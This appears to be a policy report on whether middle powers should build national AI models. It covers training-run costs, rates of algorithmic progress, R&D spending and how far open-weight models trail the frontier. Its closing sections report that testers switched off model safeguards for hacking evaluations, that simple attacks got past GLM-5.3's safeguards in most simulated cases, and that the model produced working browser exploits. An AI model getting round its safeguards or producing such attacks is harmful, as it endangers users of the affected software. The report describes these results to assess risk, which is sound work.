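*Stop funding national champions, fund benchmarks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that governments write tests of what they want from AI and make good scores a condition of selling in their markets. The author guesses that this would cost about one per cent as much as a national champion. SEA-HELM shows that a public team can build such a test, but developers might stay away from a small country that made it a condition of entry.

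### Investing in industrial strengths

Brookings sees the best opening for middle powers in physical and industrial AI, the systems that run robots, factories and power grids. American companies are less dominant in this field than in chatbots, and Japanese and European manufacturers hold production data that others cannot easily copy. China is a tougher competitor, having installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Brookings therefore recommends that middle powers concentrate on hospitals, railways, ports and similar services, where a buyer may care more about who controls a system than about its price.

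Its main tool would be public purchasing. EU authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, 200 times the public money on offer for AI gigafactories. Governments would commit a fixed share of their spending in chosen categories, and companies could borrow against the orders. European, Japanese and South Korean suppliers could bid for public contracts in one another's markets. Trade rules restrict this kind of preference, so governments would have to justify it on security grounds.

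Brookings would have countries adapt foreign open-weight models wherever they can do so safely and cheaply, but it supports some model building, including Noetra, a Japanese project that is training models for robots. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export controls. Brookings estimates that a credible version of its wider industrial plan would need several hundred billion dollars over several years. That is close to the price of Leicht's frontier project, but part of the money would come from purchases that governments make anyway.

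Other writers hope middle powers can also use their industrial strengths to secure access to American models. Chatham House advises governments to look for gaps in the supply chain, invest in one or two of them, block foreign takeovers of the companies involved and trade those companies' products for guaranteed access. Leicht argues that when AI models start designing medicines and machines, developers will still need someone to test the medicines and build the factories, and he wants middle powers to do that work.

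The record so far gives builders grounds for doubt. Tech Policy Press' *What sovereign AI budgets actually buy* describes how a Japanese state-backed fund spent $6 billion on a chip-industry supplier and gained little control that Japan's export controls did not already provide. By May 2026 the fund was considering a sale. The export controls cost no public money and put pressure on their target, but they also led it to find other suppliers. Adopting foreign models can even weaken a country's position, because the more its hospitals and offices depend on them, the more it has to lose in a dispute.

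Pooling these strengths would give allies more to bargain with, but the US government may object. In August 2026 Reuters reported a draft State Department letter telling partners they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" that conflicted with Washington's expectations. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. Brookings thinks the wording is broad enough to cover joint efforts unrelated to China, so it could be used against a shared model as easily as against a shared bargaining position.

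## What it costs to match a given level of capability

How much a government gives up by building its own model depends on the cost of making one good enough for its needs. The easiest part of that cost to estimate is the final training run, which produces the released model.

### The price of one run

Developers measure their use of chips in chip-hours, meaning one chip working for one hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert training compute into dollars with this formula:

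cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The peak is the largest number of operations one chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chip reaches in practice, which is low because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Multiplying the peak by utilisation and by 3,600 seconds gives the useful work one chip does in an hour.

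DeepSeek's R1 is a good test case because its Chinese developer published a lot about it and it performed about as well on benchmarks as OpenAI's o1 when R1 came out in January 2025. Training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 chip, which Denain and Wu assume has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 25 per cent utilisation, each chip does about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations an hour, so the run needs about 4.5 million chip-hours. At $2.25 per chip-hour, it costs about $10 million, which is within the $8–14 million range estimated for a "usable" model in Brazil or Mexico.

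The number of operations is based on Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. R1 began as DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion to process each fragment of text. Training takes about six operations per fragment for each parameter in use, so training on 14.8 trillion fragments took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers to each question, software scores them, and further training makes the better answers more likely. Epoch AI estimates that this stage took another 6 × 10²³ operations, but it had to guess how many questions DeepSeek used and thinks the true figure could easily be half as large.

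DeepSeek probably spent less than $10 million. It did much of the arithmetic in a less precise 8-bit format, in which an H800 can do about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that peak speed, 23 per cent utilisation and a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the formula gives $6.4 million. Epoch AI estimates about $5 million for V3 and $1 million for the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek later published a figure of $294,000, which heise online's *Deepseek-R1* reported as the cost of training the model, but it covers only the work done on top of V3, about 5 per cent of the total.

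Denain and Wu allow for utilisation between 15 and 35 per cent and rents between $1.50 and $3.00. Across those ranges, the same 4 × 10²⁴ operations cost from $5 million to $22 million.

Utilisation depends heavily on the skill of the team. V3 sends each fragment of text to a few specialised parts of the model on different chips, which have to keep exchanging results. Epoch AI calculates that one of several such exchanges, if sent over the cluster's ordinary network, could have taken up 11 days of a 55-day run. DeepSeek's engineers cut the delay by placing parts that often work together on neighbouring chips, but still reached only 23 per cent utilisation. A run that costs $10 million at 25 per cent utilisation would cost about $17 million at 15 per cent.

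Reinforcement learning usually has lower utilisation than pre-training, because the model spends much of the time writing answers. If utilisation had been about 5 per cent, R1's reinforcement learning would have cost as much as its pre-training despite using about a fifth as many operations. Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek achieved higher utilisation than that. Even so, a developer that relies more on reinforcement learning will pay more for each useful operation.

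Rents have also gone up. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100, which has the same peak speed as the H800, rose by almost 40 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026. Capacity for rent without a contract had sold out. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for October 2026, one from actual rentals and one from advertisements. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the latest figure, for 28 November.

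| H100 price per hour | Kind of price | Date | Cost of 4.5 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | One-year contract | October 2025 | $7.6 million |
| $2.35 | One-year contract | March 2026 | $10.6 million |
| $2.74 | Actual rentals | Mid-October 2026 | $12.3 million |
| $3.53 | Median advertised price | Mid-October 2026 | $15.9 million |
| $2.95 | Implied rental price | 28 November 2026 | $13.3 million |

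The rows mix different kinds of deal, so they don't form a single trend. They suggest that $2.25, the midpoint of Denain and Wu's range, is now too low for a government renting at short notice, and that $12–16 million is a better estimate for this run. Newer chips may not be cheaper to use. A B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, so it has to do 3.2 times as much useful work as an H100 to be worth the money.

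### How fast the required computing falls

The formula gives the price of a fixed number of operations. The price of reaching a fixed capability falls faster, because algorithmic progress reduces the number of operations needed. For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computing to train as DeepSeek V3 and did significantly worse on benchmarks.

The standard estimate is that the computing needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. It comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, whose team fitted an equation to data on hundreds of language models. The equation treats software as improving at the same steady rate for every developer, although some plainly have better methods. According to a survey in Epoch AI's newsletter, correcting for this could make the rate as much as nine times slower. The estimate also covers only pre-training,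 so it excludes gains from reinforcement learning.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a wider measure of capability. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, and then assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its software. The constant k measures how much capability extra computing buys. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computing needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb ÷ k).

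To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama. Models in the same generation share their data and methods, so differences in capability should come mostly from the amount of computing used in training. This gave an average k of 0.168. Software quality at the frontier rose by 0.297 a year, and exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about 6, so their central estimate is that the computing needed to match a given level of capability falls sixfold a year.

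The result is very sensitive to k because k is in the exponent. The first two Llama generations give rates of about five and four, but the third, with a k of 0.12, gives twenty. The researchers couldn't explain the difference, and their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

MIRI's estimate of 16 to 60 times a year uses a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each of about a dozen levels of benchmark performance, MIRI fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less computing than any earlier model, and the slope shows how fast the requirement fell. The median slope gives a rate of 16, and an average that puts more weight on the levels with better data gives almost 60. As a check, MIRI compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models released about seven and a half months apart, and the newer one did better with roughly a tenth of the computing.

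This is the most relevant measure for a middle power, because it tracks how quickly followers repeat what others have already done. But each line rests on a handful of models, with one implying a 30,000-fold fall in a year and another only a twofold fall. The steepest line starts with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later an Anthropic model that probably needed far less computing reached the same level. Software doesn't improve that much in a week, so Grok 3 probably used far more computing than it needed to, although the line stays steep without it. The author expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with a range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

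| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Paper led by Ho (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models on a combined scale of 38 benchmarks | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Followers catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | Best guess for all training | 10 times (2 to 50) |

There are good reasons to budget on the slower rates. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks without making it equally useful at work, so some of these estimates may describe the cost of matching a test score. Many recent models also do better because they reason at length before answering, which moves some of the cost from training to inference. According to a longer-term comparison in Epoch AI's newsletter, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, released in 2020, and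 scored far higher on a broad test of knowledge. Judging by how scores rise with compute, training efficiency improved two to five times a year.

### Savings that depend on large runs

A yearly rate also doesn't show where the savings come from. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the gains made from 2012 to 2023 by training small models with and without the main inventions of the period. Most of the inventions cut the computing needed by less than half, and together they cut it by less than a factor of ten. Ho's 2024 paper had estimated the total saving at about 22,000-fold.

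They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so some of what looks like steady invention may come from developers using a few inventions at ever larger scale.

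Extrapolating to the computing used for notable models in 2023, the researchers could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The move to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and Chinchilla scaling, a better way of dividing computing between model size and training text, contributed another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

The conclusions extrapolate from experiments of at most about 10¹⁸ operations to runs of around 10²³, as Epoch AI's newsletter points out. The experiments also leave out the effect of better training data. Still, the direct comparison between the two designs is convincing, and it is a problem for forecasts that apply the same saving every year, because a saving measured on a billion-dollar run may be smaller on the $200 million run that replaces it, and smaller again the year after. Gundlach and colleagues conclude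 that progress has helped developers with a lot of computing power more than small ones.

A government starting today can use these two inventions for free because both are public, but it may have to pay for other savings. Epoch AI's newsletter notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly rate would imply a million-fold gain in efficiency, yet the two models' designs are not that different. Epoch AI thinks much of the gain came from better training data, including text generated by other models. Distillation can also cut computing dramatically. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, has had more than $1 billion in revenue, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Part of the computing cost that these estimates count as saved has therefore become spending on data.

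The latest evidence from the frontier is hard to turn into a price. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The record covers 13 models, tested on OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

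If that reflects better methods, and the methods spread, followers' costs could soon fall faster too. But gw (2026), a LessWrong commenter, suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pre-training, then fixed the problem, applied two years of research at once and trained with much more computing. Larger runs would lower the loss without making any given capability cheaper. Loss also doesn't account for reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own curve. It is too early to assume from this evidence that costs will fall faster for a national project.

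### A billion-dollar capability over two years

Suppose a frontier training run costs $1 billion today. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, and chips deliver 1.49 times as much compute per dollar each year, the cost of matching today's frontier falls by a factor of 4.47 (3 × 1.49) each year. It drops to about $224 million after one year and $50 million after two. Meanwhile, the cost of a new frontier run grows 3.5 times a year, reaching $3.5 billion after one year and about $12 billion after two.

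The result depends heavily on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right:

| Yearly saving from algorithmic progress | Price after one year | Price after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $336 million | $113 million |
| 3 times | $224 million | $50 million |
| 6 times | $112 million | $13 million |
| 10 times | $67 million | $4.5 million |
| 20 times | $34 million | $1.1 million |

After two years, the highest and lowest estimated prices differ by a factor of 100. That range is too wide for a finance ministry to budget on, but even the slowest rate of decline cuts the price of the run by almost 90%. The lowest estimates are the most doubtful, because they assume that large savings continue on runs that have already become small.

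The calculation may also overstate hardware gains. Epoch AI's measure of chip performance per dollar, which is based on what buyers spend on chips, barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. A government that rents older chips may see no gain for a year or more. With no hardware gain, the $1 billion capability would cost $333 million after one year instead of $224 million. If rents rose as much as H100 contract prices did between October 2025 and March 2026, it would cost about $460 million.

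### What the run price leaves out

The formula covers only the final run, and developers spend most of their R&D compute on other work. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, which allowed Denain and Wu to compare them with OpenAI:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs | R&D compute per dollar of final run |
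|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $10.40 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $4.40 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $8.10 |

Only the R&D totals of the two Chinese companies come from formal disclosures. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of those companies' final runs with the formula above, using rough figures where a developer had not published enough. MiniMax's share depends on a video model, Hailuo 02, that may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the company's video models, the share falls to about 12 per cent.

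OpenAI's total comes from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so part of it is a forecast. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI had spread some research costs over several years. For GPT-4.5, it estimated a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the low figures gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ones gives $1.2 billion. The three percentages are therefore approximate, but final runs would still be a minority of the spending even if the error were large.

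The new ratios are higher than the range Lu and colleagues cited, in which a project takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of its final run. One reason may be that the new ratios include all of a company's spending on R&D compute, including basic research. They also compare dollars rather than computing, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Dollars are the more useful measure for a government. At $4.40 to $10.40 of R&D compute for each dollar spent on the final run, the $10 million example implies $45–105 million of R&D compute. Matching the billion-dollar capability after two years with a $50 million run implies $220–520 million.

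A country that is catching up might do better, since it can learn from published work which ideas are worth trying. MiniMax's higher share fits that theory, but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle it. A first national project could skip much of the basic research, but an inexperienced team would probably also waste more computing on failed runs.

Computing is only part of the budget. Epoch AI has broken down total spending at three companies, in millions of dollars:

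| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total spending | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

Anthropic's figures come from press reports of the company's projections. MiniMax's R&D figure is slightly inconsistent with the earlier table, because together they show three quarters costing more than the four quarters that include them, but the difference is too small to matter here.

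MiniMax and Z.ai are a better guide for a middle power than Anthropic, which spent over ten times as much on computing in a year as both combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. For each dollar of R&D compute, MiniMax spent 34 cents on staff and Z.ai spent 39. With staff included, the $10 million run becomes a project of about $60 million on MiniMax's proportions and $115 million on Z.ai's. These totals exclude inference and the companies' other costs.

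Salaries also limit how far the total cost can fall. At the rates in the table, MiniMax was paying its staff about $64 million a year and Z.ai about $144 million. Both sums are larger than the $50 million that a training run matching today's billion-dollar model would cost in two years. By then, a further fall in the price of computing would lower total costs only a little for a national developer of that size.

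Inference costs depend on how much people use the model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of running models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between 2024 and 2025. The price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Better software accounted for about a threefold yearly fall, and cheaper hardware and competition accounted for the rest. Prices fell much faster for the strongest models, by a factor of 31 a year on the science test, than for the weakest, by a factor of 1.7.

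However, the total cost of running each test stayed flat or rose, because developers moved to larger models that reason for longer. A government's bill is likely to stay flat or rise too if its staff expect better answers every year. Renting 1,000 H100s around the clock at the late-November price would cost about $26 million a year, more than twice the cost of the $10 million training run.

Models also age. A government that wants to stay two years behind the frontier has to train again as the frontier moves, and each new target cost 3.5 times as much to reach as the last. With the same assumptions as before, including a threefold yearly saving from algorithmic progress, the cost of the final run alone would be:

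| Years from now | New frontier run | Run that stays one year behind | Run that stays two years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.5 billion | $224 million | $14 million |
| 2 | $12 billion | $783 million | $50 million |
| 3 | $43 billion | $2.7 billion | $175 million |

The cost of matching any given model falls every year, but the cost of staying a fixed time behind the frontier rises as fast as the cost of the frontier run, which grows by a factor of 3.5 a year. Accepting one more year of lag makes the run about 15.6 times cheaper, because the model being matched cost 3.5 times less to train and another year of savings cuts the cost of matching it by a further factor of 4.47. A government with a constant budget therefore falls about five and a half months further behind every year, or a little under four if algorithmic progress cuts costs tenfold a year.

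## How far followers trail the leaders, and when the gap matters

A government that plans to build models behind the frontier needs to know how far behind the strongest followers already are. Most of the evidence comes from comparing closed American models with the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese. Estimates of the lag range from four to ten months, and much of the variation comes from the choice of test.

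### How researchers measure the lag

The best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the frontier score was no higher. An earlier calculation, for January 2023 to October 2025, gave three months.

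The test for "no better" is generous. Scores on the index have error margins, so Epoch AI re-estimates them many times from resampled results. It counts a follower as level with the leader if the follower scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the re-estimates. If the follower's central score has to be higher, the average lag grows to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. The frontier had passed that level in November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, so under the stricter rule Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release.

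The gap looks even longer when measured in points. Open-weight models trailed by 8 points on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other. Epoch AI has also compared the best Chinese and American models since 2023. The Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a lag of four to fourteen months.

Government testers run the models themselves. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills, which were tested with 70 short tasks and several "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. One range has 32 steps and would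 take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched four-month-old frontier models on the short tasks, but on the ranges it matched only one that was almost seven months old.

Two later results cover newer models. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* places Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on an index of cyber skills. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a Moonshot model from October 2026 matched an Anthropic model from June on three harder ranges.

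One forum study used 17 benchmarks to measure how long an open-weight model took to reach a given score after a closed model first did. OpenAI's o1-preview reached several scores in September 2024 that DeepSeek R1 reached in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

| Study | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight model and the frontier, general index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
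| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models | 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and ranges | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Index of cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Harder cyber ranges | About 4 months, or 5 counting from the release of the weights |
| Forum study | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
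| Forum study | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

### Why public tests flatter followers

Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so developers can tune a model to them, and the answers can end up in its training data. Private benchmarks keep their questions secret. The forum study found a lag almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, and Epoch AI also thinks its four-month estimate understates the gap for this reason.

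CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the choice of test matters. The scores are percentages, and CAISI turned off the extra safeguards on the American models so they would not refuse the hacking tasks.

| Test | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition | Yes | 97.8 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions | Yes | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
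| Fixing faults in published software | Yes | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting a program in another language | No | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on a web browser's code | Yes | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Z.ai placed its model, GLM-5.2, between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. But GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on the rewriting test, which CAISI wrote itself. The test's secrecy doesn't fully explain the gap, because the gap is also wide on the browser test, which is public. The mathematics and science tests are too easy to separate strong models, since all three score above 90 per cent.

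Companies also hold back some of their best models, and Epoch AI's index omits models without enough public scores. Both make the frontier look closer than it is.

Other errors make the gap look larger than it is. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their test questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of open-weight models, so it has probably underrated them slightly. The forum study also relied on an AI model to make the first judgement about which results to count. A lag of six to eight months on demanding work seems a fair estimate, with four months as the optimistic figure.

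### Where middle-power models stand

Few middle-power models appear on the same scale. Epoch AI's data include the Emirati model Falcon-40B and several from the French company Mistral:

| Model | Country and release | Score | American model for comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | United Arab Emirates, May 2023 | 104 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 126 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | France, April 2024 | 121 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 126 |
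| Mistral Medium 3 | France, May 2025 | 135 | o3, April 2025 | 147 |

Mixtral 8x22B was still behind GPT-4 thirteen months after GPT-4 came out. Mistral Medium 3, also French, did better but was at least six months behind, since Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached about the same score in October 2024. However, the error margin on Mistral Medium 3's score is wide, from 125 to 136.

Mistral Medium 3 compares less well with free models. DeepSeek R1 scored 139 in January 2025, and anyone could download it four months before Medium 3 went on sale. R1 reasons at length before it answers, so it costs more to run, but DeepSeek's updated V3, which doesn't reason this way, also scored slightly higher than Medium 3. These results are at least eighteen months old, so they are weak evidence of what Mistral or the Gulf developers can do now. But they show that a well-funded European company with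 experienced researchers had trouble beating the free models.

### Keeping up with a tenth of the computing

Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter in April 2026, asked how developers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing manage to stay so close. They can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or distil the leaders' models. He points out that a method closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both become twice as efficient, the gap stays tenfold.

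Ho doubts that followers can out-invent the leaders. Scarce computing pushes followers to be economical, and DeepSeek has developed widely admired ways to save memory and to train reasoning. A company with smaller training runs can also risk an untested design. But testing ideas takes computing, and some inventions save more on larger runs. Leading companies also pay more. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns about $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The Transformer and the first reasoning models both came from companies with plenty of computing.

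Followers have had more success copying the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite having little public information. After OpenAI released o1, several developers produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Ho still doubts that copying can make up a tenfold difference. Even a follower that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders moved on. Leaders can also copy, especially from developers that publish their work.

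The evidence is strongest for distillation, which takes little data. Researchers have distilled R1 using about 4 billion fragments of text, 0.03 per cent of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion fragments that way.

How much a distilled model learns depends on its size and on the subject. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models:

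| Model | Parameters in use | School mathematics | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, small | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Mathematics scores held up even in small models, but science scores, which depend more on broad knowledge, fell quickly as models got smaller. Ho guesses that distillation makes training several times more efficient across a wide range of subjects. One of his examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training text, although distillation was only one of the methods used to train it. Distilled models may also score better on benchmarks than they perform in use, and they still need large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task.

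Ho concludes that followers probably can't close a tenfold compute gap, though he thinks distillation narrows it severalfold and doesn't rule out a breakthrough. That fits the measured lags quite well. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the frontier's effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A follower using the same methods with a tenth of the compute would trail the leaders by log 10 ÷ log 15 = 0.85 years, or about ten months. If distillation cut the shortfall to 2.5-fold, the lag would be about four months. A large compute gap can therefore mean a lag of only months, though the inputs are too rough for the agreement with measured lags to prove much.

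A national project would be in a weaker position than the Chinese developers. A $10 million training run implies $45–105 million of spending on R&D compute, and Anthropic spent 39 to 91 times that in 2025. The same calculation gives a lag of 16 to 20 months, or 10 to 14 if distillation made the project four times more efficient. Frontier budgets have grown since 2025, so a project starting now would probably be further behind.

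### Whether the leaders will pull away

When progress speeds up, a follower that stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A follower that stayed four months behind throughout would have ended up almost twice as many points behind as before the speedup.

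OpenAI's pretraining-loss record suggests that the frontier may be speeding up again. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its newest models. The company says a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra and Denain of the American evaluation group METR date the start of the sevenfold speed-up to February 2026.

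The lag would soon grow if followers couldn't match that pace, but there are reasons to wait before assuming it will. METR returned to the subject in a 5 December note, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Broad measures of capability, including Epoch AI's index, show no such break. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, so a model that predicts the next fragment much better may not be equally better at a long task. gw thinks OpenAI was applying a backlog of research in one go, which it can't repeat with the same backlog, and cites its president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026 as two years of work.

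Ho gives two other reasons to expect a wider gap. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips while export controls limit Chinese companies, and Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap may already be widening. Leaders can also make more use of the best models in their own research, an advantage that could grow even if the difference in computing did not. In April, Ho called the gains from this noticeable but not yet decisive.

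Outsiders have little evidence for judging how far AI R&D has accelerated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its testers found most informative, because the company wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Leaders that guard their methods this closely will be harder to copy.

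Safety policy could narrow the gap instead. Kaplan describes a proposal by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, under which each developer would stop at agreed limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. If only the leaders stopped, the followers would catch up. No single company has a large lead. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and just behind the joint leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

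### Four possible futures

The four scenarios from Winter-Levy and his Carnegie colleagues combine fast or slow progress with a large or small frontier premium. The authors place Chokepoint World where progress is fast and the premium large. The names of the other three suggest where they belong:

| Scenario | Progress | Premium | What a national model behind the frontier would be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
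| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Little, because free models are nearly as good as the best |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Little, because it ages quickly and newer free models replace it |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | More, because it stays useful for longer if the best models are off limits |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Useful for basic services, but soon too weak for contests with rivals |

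The values in the last column follow from the two variables and are not Carnegie's. They assume that the national model is about as good as the free ones. A much better national model would be worth more in the bottom two rows.

In Chokepoint World, a small group of companies uses vast computing power to make rapid gains, and learns to block distillation and protect its methods. The United States restricts access to the best models, and the most promising response for some middle powers is to control a part of the supply chain that Washington needs. Winter-Levy and his colleagues think such leverage would help in almost any future.

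The gap therefore depends heavily on distillation. By the earlier calculation, a follower with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would go from four months behind to ten if it could no longer learn from their models. The Carnegie paper warns that heavy spending on computing could speed up progress and widen the premium at the same time.

Progress is currently fast. The premium is harder to place because it differs so much from one kind of work to another.

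### When six months matter

A lead of a few months matters most in a race against an opponent. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave selected defenders early access. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within five months of the announcement, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which has similar skills and weak safeguards. Simple techniques got past those safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of Anthropic's simulated attacks.

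Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about an open rival, but others have found the same skills. A study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser. The model worked from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users, and it produced working attacks for six releases at about $1,000 each. A government that relied on open-weight models would have received this ability at the same time as criminals, without the months that Anthropic's chosen defenders had to prepare.

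A six-month lag can also matter more after a sudden jump in capability. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber skill in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its July estimate did not predict how soon open models would match them. A government six months behind just after those jumps was missing much more than one six months behind a year earlier.

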